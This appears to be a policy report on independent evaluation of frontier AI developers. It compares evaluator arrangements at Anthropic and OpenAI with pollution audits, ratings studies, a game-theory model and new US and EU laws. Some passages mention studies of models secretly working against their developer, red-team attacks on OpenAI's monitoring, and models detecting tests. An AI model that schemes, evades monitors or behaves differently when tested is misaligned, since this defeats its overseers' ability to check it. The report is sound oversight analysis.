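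Anthropic said that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. These include its partnership with Faculty, which it had introduced a month earlier as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, which Anthropic pays, therefore has less freedom to publish than METR, which covers its own costs. METR's longer history with Anthropic may explain this difference better than the money does, but the difference is still awkward for anyone hoping that company fees will buy independent scrutiny.

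Anthropic compares the arrangement with the supervision of large banks, where regulators station permanent examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier developer, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also trying to design their own tests. He pointed out that big banks have whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more positive and hoped the arrangement would become standard. Krell is probably right that six people are too few, but the comparison has a more basic flaw because a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

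### The dismissals at OpenAI

While these talks were under way, OpenAI fired three employees for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. OpenAI disputed this account. CNBC reported that the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that working with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

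All three had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, according to TheZvi. Both sides could be telling the truth, since an employee who gives an evaluator a document without permission may be breaking a company rule while helping a safety investigation. Without knowing what the three shared and what the policy allowed, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for helping.

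The reason may matter less to the evaluators than the effect on the remaining staff. Working inside a company helps evaluators largely because staff can point them to logs or meetings that a formal request would have missed. Staff who fear for their jobs will answer only the question asked. Anthropic has at least told its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

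### What OpenAI has agreed to

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. This was a large step beyond what OpenAI had described in the Future of Life Institute's (2025) survey of developers. It said then that it gave outside testers early and near-final versions of its o3 model and reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". The new assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists as source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible.

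Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. The assessors will examine four claims:

- that training gave the models no incentive for such behaviour
- that strong tests don't bring it out
- that the models haven't attempted it during internal use
- that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it

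Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions.

The rule on interviews is stricter. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could report this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. OpenAI also selects which staff Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

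METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intended, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and reward. METR can choose its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader survey. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

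Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because these models can do damage before any customer sees them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.

Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. TheZvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right, since OpenAI is the main audience for the findings. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

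OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing for their tests. According to the marketing firm Stan Ventures, it previously compensated assessors with money or subsidised computing, regardless of the result. METR's rule against company fees applies here too.

OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. It didn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September, and the terms fall well short of it. TheZvi points out that the assessors have no access to Slack, the company's internal chat, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers also saw the agreements as a retreat and said the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They have an obvious grievance, but the published terms support much of their criticism. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase,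 so it may still offer more.

### What the companies could take back

| What a company could withdraw | What that would cost the company | What would bind it |
|---|---|---|
| Desks, laptops and internal access | Bad publicity and the loss of a credible outside opinion | A contract with a long fixed term, or a law requiring access |
| The next project | Very little, especially if nobody has announced it | A published schedule with a minimum scope |
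| Fees | Possibly a strained business relationship | Several years' money paid in advance to a fund it doesn't control |
| Free computing | Less testing, and perhaps some criticism | Independent funding for computing, plus a right to use the models |
| Permission to publish a passage | A public objection from the evaluator | A neutral referee who can read the full text |
| Employees' freedom to talk | Less warning of its own mistakes | Legal protection for staff who speak to evaluators |

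Most of these consequences are for the company's reputation, so they depend on how many people are paying attention. Many people were in the autumn of 2026. The Hugging Face attack was recent, both companies were seeking enormous valuations, and California sued OpenAI in the same week that OpenAI announced its assessors, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Under these conditions, Anthropic relaxed its position on publication within days, but OpenAI still offered much less than the employee-level access Altman had promised only two months earlier. Companies seem unlikely to become more generous once the public has moved on.

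OpenAI could stop working with Apollo and Transluce without breaking an agreement. Apollo's work ends after four months and Transluce's first project after six weeks, and OpenAI could decline to arrange anything further. Reuters' report on Anthropic's terms mentions no minimum period for METR's access.

A company may keep evaluators out of self-interest, because they find faults it would want to fix. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. But a company can learn about such weaknesses from a private report, so its interest in fixing them gives it a reason to keep something like the Goodfire arrangement and much less reason to keep letting METR publish its findings.

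METR admitted that the need for companies' cooperation shaped its risk report on four developers, and this need affected the Hugging Face report too. METR and Redwood said they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions in response to OpenAI's feedback.

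Evaluators could strengthen their position by refusing to work below common minimum terms, and the September letter was a step toward that. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which weakens this strategy. If METR left, a consultancy could replace it, and much of the public would not know the difference.

Pooled or public money, which Anthropic says it wants, would cover the fees and could pay for the computing, but the company would still control access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators, and that changing this would take a law that requires outside evaluation and specifies how extensive it must be.

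## Gujarat's pollution audits: an experiment on who pays the auditor

For more than a decade, the Indian state of Gujarat required plants to have outside pollution audits but let them choose and pay their auditors. Four economists, working with the state's pollution regulator, then ran a trial that changed these terms for half of the participating plants and kept them for the other half. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), they reported that auditors on the old terms often gave false readings, and that the new terms removed most of the false reporting.

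The audits began in 1996, after farmers sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal and the Gujarat High Court responded by ordering yearly audits of polluting plants. This history comes from *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a nonprofit that funds evaluations of development programmes, including this trial. An auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured its pollution and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

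The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the board strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. Manufacturers went to court to end the audits, complaining that the board never used the reports. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), the High Court refused in 2010 and ordered the board to use the reports.

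### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to the new terms.

| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
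| Re-measurement | Very little oversight of any kind | Unannounced visits to re-check 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher or lower pay in the second year |

Engineering colleges re-measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the second year the researchers tied each auditor's pay to how closely the two sets of readings agreed. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

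Towards the end, the colleges also re-measured a sample of the plants still audited on the old terms, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings from the same plants in both groups.

### Reported and actual pollution

Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors put about 16% of readings over the limit and the colleges about 44%. Auditors also placed 73% of their particulate readings just under the limit, which made plants look legal but not suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

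Under the new terms, auditors reported about 33% of readings as over the limit, while the colleges found 38%. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to 5%. Some cheating probably continued, because auditors still reported more particulate readings just under the limit than the colleges found.

The evidence suggests that the new scheme changed how auditors reported and did not simply attract more honest firms. In 2010, 15 audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance when it worked on the new terms.

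About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Plants on the new terms polluted 0.21 standard deviations less (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% fall for air and water pollutants combined, which obscures the difference between them.

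The average also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. Accurate audits reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to act on them. When it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time, compared with under 10% when the excess was less than half the limit.

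### Why the trial does not isolate the payer

The researchers simultaneously changed the choice of auditor, the source and size of the fee, and the amount of checking. They couldn't measure the effect of each change separately because 473 plants were too few to divide into more groups.

The researchers have some indirect evidence on two of the changes. Reported pollution on the new terms had been falling as plants cleaned up, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Among plants on the old terms, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently re-measured one of those auditors' other clients. Both findings are tentative because the researchers did not randomise either comparison. There is no comparable evidence for the central pool.

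Paying auditors from a pool would probably have done little by itself. If plants could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would still have won more work. Without re-measurement, auditors could have taken a higher fee and kept inventing readings. Random assignment alone would also have been weak, because auditors could have taken bribes with little risk of exposure. Replacing Anthropic's payments to Accenture with money from a pool would therefore copy only one part of the package that worked in Gujarat.

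### Who paid, and what the state kept

Research funders financed the pool, which the researchers describe as money "raised for the study". Their backers included 3ie and America's National Science Foundation. If the pool paid for every report these plants filed, the fees came to about $290,000 over two years. The board told the plants by letter that they would not have to pay the auditor. The trial therefore didn't test a pool funded by industry, through a levy for instance. Auditors might have been just as honest under such a pool, but the plants would have had more reason to fight it. Manufacturers had already gone to court over the existing audits.

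*Online Appendix for "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors"* puts the cost of re-measurement at only $180 per plant a year, a fifth of the audit fee. Better auditing cost another $400 and pollution-control equipment $670, for a total of $1,250 per plant. The researchers left their own administrative costs, $60,000 in all, out of this total because the board already had staff to run the audits.

They compare these costs with benefits of $7,274 per plant, a figure they call tentative. It looks unreliable because 62% of it comes from lower particulate pollution, and the trial did not find a statistically significant fall in air pollution overall.

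The board's leaders approved the changes in 2012, but the court that had created the audits also had to agree. Since the new rules took effect in January 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state, and the plants have paid a set fee. On-site re-measurement, which needs people in the field every year, had still not begun in 2019, when 3ie reported that officials were checking the audit reports themselves. A former official said the board had taken up the suggestions that were "practicable".

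The board was still assigning auditors at random for the 2020–21 audits, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020). But in 2022 India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) published a critical review of 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues* describes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and the board's own inspection data. Only six of the reports estimated a plant's total emissions, and five of those got the calculation wrong. The public could not see any of the 26 reports. The CAG concluded that the missing data and the secrecy defeated the purpose of the scheme.

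Twenty-six reports are a small sample, and readings from different days can differ without anyone falsifying them. Without re-measurement, which the board left out, the review can't establish whether auditors had gone back to inventing results. The board has also had fewer people to re-measure since 2018, when the state abolished 223 of its 728 posts. By March 2021, 105 of the remaining posts were vacant.

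Other states showed interest but didn't follow Gujarat's example. Under a circular from Odisha's pollution board, OSPCB (2017), auditors would be selected at random and the board would pay them from set charges on industry. This is close to the package in the trial, but 3ie found that Odisha had not implemented any changes by 2019.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued audit rules for the whole country. The rules require auditors to be assigned at random but leave fees to later guidelines. They also refer in places to auditors taking work directly from a plant's owner, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. A Policy Circle commentary, *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, argues that the system will still need pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators.

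### Bond ratings and factory inspections

Bond ratings offer a cleaner test of whether it matters who pays. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings until 1974, then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the switch. Standard & Poor's was stricter than Moody's while investors paid it. After the switch, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the agency had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

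This design changes the payer and leaves the bond the same. But only one agency switched, and only once, so something else that happened at Standard & Poor's around 1974 could explain part of the change. Higher ratings are also not necessarily less accurate, since the agency may have been too strict before.

Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from credit ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

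Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed a much larger sample in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), covering nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers to global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, but also when a member of the team had inspected the factory before or when the team had less training or experience.

The payer wasn't assigned at random in these factories. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may have better conditions, and statistical adjustment can't fully rule this out. The researchers also had no second inspection, so they could count the violations that auditors reported but not those they missed. The Gujarat experiment has the independent measurements that both of these studies lack, while the bond study comes closest to isolating the effect of who pays. Together, the three studies make it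 fairly likely that payment by the audited company encourages leniency, but they don't show how much leniency would remain if a pool paid the auditor and the company still chose which auditor to use.

### A model of payment for AI auditors

Pay can also depend on what the auditor finds. In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) study how a government might reward AI auditors whose quality it can't observe. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whichever strategies earn more, to simulate 50 auditors and 50 AI companies.

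Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good tests. A good auditor loses 1 unit of profit before any reward and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A poor one breaks even and catches nobody. The companies see which kind they face, then race each other to market. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster, and an auditor who catches the company slows it down. A company can be safe always, never, or only when its auditor is good.

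The government can pay a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Or it can pay every auditor 1.2 units and take the money back if an unsafe company slips through. The paper calls the bounty an "Adversarial Incentive" and the refundable payment a "Vigilant Incentive". Putting its numbers into its payoff formulas gives these average profits for the auditor:

| Companies are safe | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Refundable payment, good auditor | Refundable payment, poor auditor |
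|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Never | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The bounty fails because companies behave safely when they face a good auditor, which leaves the auditor with no violations to catch. Auditors then stop investing, and companies become unsafe again. The refundable payment makes good auditing more profitable in the middle row, where companies adjust to the auditor they face. In simulated cases where skipping safety was profitable for a company but bad for society, this was enough to make many auditors invest and many companies behave safely. The effect was weaker with only 10 companies in the market, and frontier AI has fewer.

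The result depends most on whether the government discovers what auditors miss. If it discovers only a share *q* of the misses, a poor auditor in the middle row keeps 1.2 × (1 − *q*) on average, and good auditing pays better only when *q* is above 83%. If the government discovers one miss in five, the payment has to exceed 5 units instead of 1. Bova et al. acknowledge that their scheme needs a government with a strong capacity to monitor the AI market. The scheme also needs public money for the payments, so AI oversight would still depend on the state.

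Gujarat's bonus avoided this problem by rewarding auditors whose readings matched a second measurement, whether or not the plant was breaking the law. Regulators could therefore identify careless auditors without waiting for a disaster.

### How far pollution readings resemble AI evaluations

A pollution reading can be checked against a legal limit, and two competent people who sample the same chimney a few days apart should get similar results. AI evaluations have no equivalent measurement. When a test doesn't reveal a dangerous ability, the model may lack it or the evaluator may not have tried hard enough to find it. A second team that also finds nothing could have made the same mistake.

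Re-running an evaluator's tests on the same model would expose invented results, the main problem in Gujarat, but not a weak choice of tests, which is probably the bigger danger in AI. A government could check for weak tests by training a hidden flaw into a model and seeing whether the evaluator finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical scheme, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. The government would know what the evaluator should find, but a planted flaw may be easier to detect than one that training produced by accident.

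Spot checks also work better on auditors who do a lot of similar work. In 2010 an audit firm in the trial had about six plants on the new terms, or 18 visits, so it had about a 2% chance of never being re-measured. At the same rate of spot checks, an AI evaluator that did four assessments a year would have a 41% chance of going unchecked that year, so a checker would have to sample tests within every assessment.

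A similar shortage limits random assignment. Gujarat's software can draw from dozens of interchangeable firms, but few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, and choosing randomly among two or three would not change much. An evaluator also needs months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. Longer assignments would suit AI, but they would also give evaluators and developers more time to become friendly.

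Scheduled tests are a weakness in both fields. Gujarat's auditors agreed their visits with the plants in advance, so a plant could run its filters only for that day. The colleges avoided this by arriving unannounced. An AI model may detect a test from its content, however, so a surprise visit to the developer would not necessarily show how the model normally behaves.

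## California, Illinois and Congress: creating a market for evaluators by law

Gujarat's auditors could count on demand for their work because a court had ordered plants to have audits, but evaluators of frontier AI can lose a client whenever a developer decides it wants no more scrutiny. In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws meant to strengthen outside evaluation, and a bill in Congress would go further than either. One of the California laws and the federal bill build on a proposal from Fathom, a policy nonprofit, for government to license private evaluators and for the companies they evaluate to pay them.

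### Fathom's proposal

Fathom introduced its plan in June 2025, but the idea is older. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces it to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposed that developers should have to buy oversight from private regulators licensed by government. It also credits the policy writer Dean Ball, who compares his own version to bank supervision.

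In Fathom's account, a government first uses public feedback to set goals for AI safety or acceptable risk. It then authorises several independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies of technical experts independent of the industry. Each IVO develops technical criteria for meeting the government's goals and checks companies against them. Officials need to know whether an IVO's tests are any good, but not how to test a model themselves. Judging the tests is still hard, but it takes fewer people.

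Hadfield would make developers pay for oversight, whereas Fathom made its system voluntary. A company that passed would get what Fathom called a "gold standard" seal of approval. According to Fathom, it would also get some legal protection through a rebuttable presumption. Under such a presumption, a court accepts one side's position on a point unless the other side disproves it. The evaluators' income would therefore depend on how much companies valued the seal and the protection.

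The model appeals to legislatures largely because companies pay for the evaluations and the state pays at most for licensing. Licensing is supposed to protect independence, because an IVO that flattered its clients could lose its licence. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could become beholden to AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". An opinion article in Fortune (2026) compares the model to financial auditing, noting that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. However, those companies do pay their auditors, and American law requires a separate body to inspect the auditors' work.

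### California: approved evaluators, but no duty to hire them

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a system for approving independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's official source, and an early draft followed Fathom's plan closely. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's successive versions, shows that the legislature removed much of that draft. Under the early draft, the state attorney general would have approved private certifiers for three years at a time and charged them fees. If a certifier had approved a model and someone sued its developer over an injury or damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care.

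The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither the fees nor the presumption. It gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as its pay does not depend on the results. It must not depend on that company for its operations or management, and it must tell the state each year about funding changes that affect its independence.

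The act does not require any developer to hire an IVO. If someone sues a developer, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so it probably helps the developer little more than the evidence it could have offered anyway. California has kept Fathom's system for approving evaluators but dropped most of what would have brought them customers. The act has no fee clause, so the state must pay for the agency's work from its own budget.

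AB 1405 deals with auditors more generally. Under the final text, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so it might not include tests of what a model can do, such as METR's.

A registered auditor may not have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable audit fee doesn't count as one by itself. It may not audit its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the client in whatever the audit covers. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would have made them wait another 12 months, but the final version lets them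 apply as soon as the audit ends.

Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead. The auditor must give its report to the client, but the act does not require anyone to publish it.

Auditors pay annual fees, which may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The agency put that cost at $5 million to $10 million a year for a 2025 draft, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 firms registered and split the full cost equally, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a nonprofit with ten staff might decide not to register. The state could set lower fees and cover the rest with taxes.

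These figures weaken the claim that certification is cheap. California may spend about as much on its register as AAL-2 audits of six frontier developers would cost. The comparison is a little unfair to California, since the register covers many kinds of AI audit, not just audits of frontier models.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit by an auditor of the developer's choice

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Another firm, Latham & Watkins, calls SB 315 the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

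The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies. The act defines catastrophic risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

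The auditor needs "demonstrated competence" but no licence. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not tie the payment to the results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, a term the act's definitions don't explain. Shares would clearly count, but a sales partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic might not. California's wording, which includes business relationships, seems more likely to cover such a partnership.

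Auditors get access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require them to read this material on its premises and can restrict their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditors' report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

The audit mostly checks whether a company has kept its own promises, so a developer that adopted a weak plan and followed it carefully could pass. Compliance with a plan is easier to audit than the safety of a model, and even a general auditing firm could do much of the work, but the public would learn less from a clean report than it might expect.

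The Daily Herald reports that developers also owe proportional fees to cover the state's cost of administering the act, and that penalties can reach $3 million per violation. The Illinois act therefore comes closer than any other enacted law to oversight without public money.

### The FRONTIER bill: licences and compulsory assessments

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom helped draft, in July 2026. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters in September that he had met one of the sponsors to support the IVO provision. The act had not become law when CNBC wrote about it in October, and by then President Trump had chosen a voluntary accord with the companies.

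The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets different duties for two sizes of developer, measured over three years.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Yearly audit of compliance with its own safety plan | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |
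| Does the check cover the adequacy of the plan? | No | Yes |
| First deadline | One year after the act becomes law | One year after the government licenses the first IVO able to take on the work |

The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not suppress an unwelcome finding before officials saw it. If officials thought the developer had redacted too much of the public version, an under secretary of commerce would decide whether each redaction was justified, a role that no one has under Anthropic's agreement with METR.

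To get a licence, an IVO would have to disclose its funding and show that it is independent of the AI industry, even though all its clients would be AI developers. The bill requires a very large developer to "retain" an IVO, which implies that the developer chooses and pays it, but sets no rules on the fee. The department would have to decide how much industry money an IVO can take and still count as independent.

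The strongest protection against leniency is that the department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model that IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Like the refundable payment that Bova et al. modelled, the rule works only if the government finds out what the IVO missed. The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which is the closest these laws come to Gujarat's repeat measurements.

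Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few small evaluators could risk a billion-dollar claim. But with this much immunity, a careless IVO would risk little besides its licence.

The bill would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. The fee would not cover licensing and supervising IVOs, so taxpayers would pay for the most demanding part of the government's work. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on whether there are enough IVOs and whether they are independent.

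Finally, the federal bill would stop states from imposing new third-party auditing duties on AI developers. This would probably end the Illinois audits. California's register might survive because it regulates auditors, and SB 813 imposes no duties on developers.

### The European arrangement

The European Union uses both evaluators hired by AI companies and a public panel of experts. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to meet those duties. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The company appoints the evaluator and so presumably pays it.

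The scientific panel began work on 1 June 2026 with 60 members, according to TNW. At least 80% must come from countries in the EU, the European Free Trade Association or the European Economic Area, with no more than three from any one country. The panel can issue a formal alert when a model poses a concrete risk at European level, which allows the European Commission to investigate. One third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

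The panel doesn't need to win clients, so it can raise an alarm without losing income. But it relies on evidence from elsewhere, and TNW points out that the arrangement leaves open who pays for the computing needed to investigate a model.

| | Is evaluation compulsory? | Who pays the evaluator | Who pays for the government's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The developer, if it hires one | Taxpayers |
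| California AB 1405 | No | The audited company | Registered auditors, perhaps with help from taxpayers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for large developers | The developer | Developers |
| FRONTIER bill | Yes, for large developers | The developer | Developers for their own registration, taxpayers for licensing IVOs |
| EU | For signatories of the code, with exceptions | Presumably the developer | Presumably the EU budget |

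### What happens when one client leaves

None of these schemes stops a developer from replacing an evaluator it dislikes. Suppose an evaluator has five clients, each paying $2 million a year. It spends $9 million a year, mostly on staff, tests and machines that it must keep whether it has four clients or five, and makes a profit of $1 million. If it criticizes one client in a report and that client hires someone else the following year, its revenue falls to $8 million while its costs stay about the same, so it loses about $1 million.

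Each client provides 20% of the evaluator's revenue, but its profit margin is only 10%, so losing one would cause a loss if its costs stayed the same. With ten clients paying $1 million each, it would break even after losing one. But it may not be able to find ten frontier developers, let alone persuade them all to hire it. Even without a bribe, managers who know the figures might soften a sentence or give a client another month to fix a problem before reporting it.

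The table shows how different legal rules would change the evaluator's finances in the year after the critical report, treating all its costs as fixed.

| Rule | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on tying pay to the results | $8 million | $1 million loss |
| Compulsory audits, but the developer chooses the auditor | $8 million, or $10 million if a rival's former client arrives | $1 million loss, or $1 million profit |
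| Central fund pays, but the developer still chooses | $8 million | $1 million loss |
| Three-year contract that the developer can't end early | $10 million until the contract ends | $1 million profit until then |
| Regulator or random draw assigns the auditor | $10 million | $1 million profit |

SB 813, SB 315 and the FRONTIER bill's yearly audit provision all ban tying an evaluator's pay to the results. This year's fee therefore can't depend on the results, but the evaluator in the example is worried about losing next year's. Compulsory audits ensure that the developer hires an evaluator, and if all evaluators were equally strict, those that lost clients would tend to gain others. A single lenient firm would undermine this by attracting all the developers that wanted an easier report.

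Only the last two rules remove the immediate threat, and none of the American texts contains either. If the FRONTIER bill passes, the Commerce Department might be able to add something similar through its conflict-of-interest rules. California's agency has less room to do so because SB 813 does not require developers to hire an evaluator.

The threat of losing its licence gives an evaluator a financial reason to report problems. Suppose a critical report would certainly lose the evaluator one of its five clients, while hiding the problem would lose it all five if the government found out. Counting revenue alone, it would be risking $10 million to protect $2 million, so hiding the problem would pay only if the chance of discovery was below 20%. For subtle failures in a model's safeguards, the chance may well be lower than that.

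Reserves would help too. METR had $5.4 million in reserves at the end of 2024, enough to cover losses of $1 million a year for about five years. A legislature could require evaluators to hold reserves, but this would make it harder for new ones to start.

### How many evaluators the market could support

A competitive market needs enough customers to keep several good firms in business. If Illinois's law covers eight developers and each spends $1 million a year on its audit, the whole compulsory market is worth $8 million, less than the revenue of the one evaluator in the example. The FRONTIER bill's continuing assessments would be worth more. If they cost about as much as AAL-3 audits, six very large developers would spend roughly $24 million a year between them, which might support two or three evaluators of the same size. (The developers would still be paying, though, which Brundage and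 colleagues rule out for AAL-3.)

The under secretary could raise the bill's size thresholds but not lower them, so a rule change could only reduce the number of companies required to hire an IVO. Specialists might still get work, because an IVO could subcontract part of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole. A biosecurity group, for example, wouldn't need to learn how to audit corporate governance.

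Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, shows that private money is already available. Its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026. This growth came before any American law made an outside audit compulsory. Vals also announced a $40 million funding round in August. If each employee costs $400,000 a year, including computing and other expenses, the new money alone would support a staff of 30 for more than three years.

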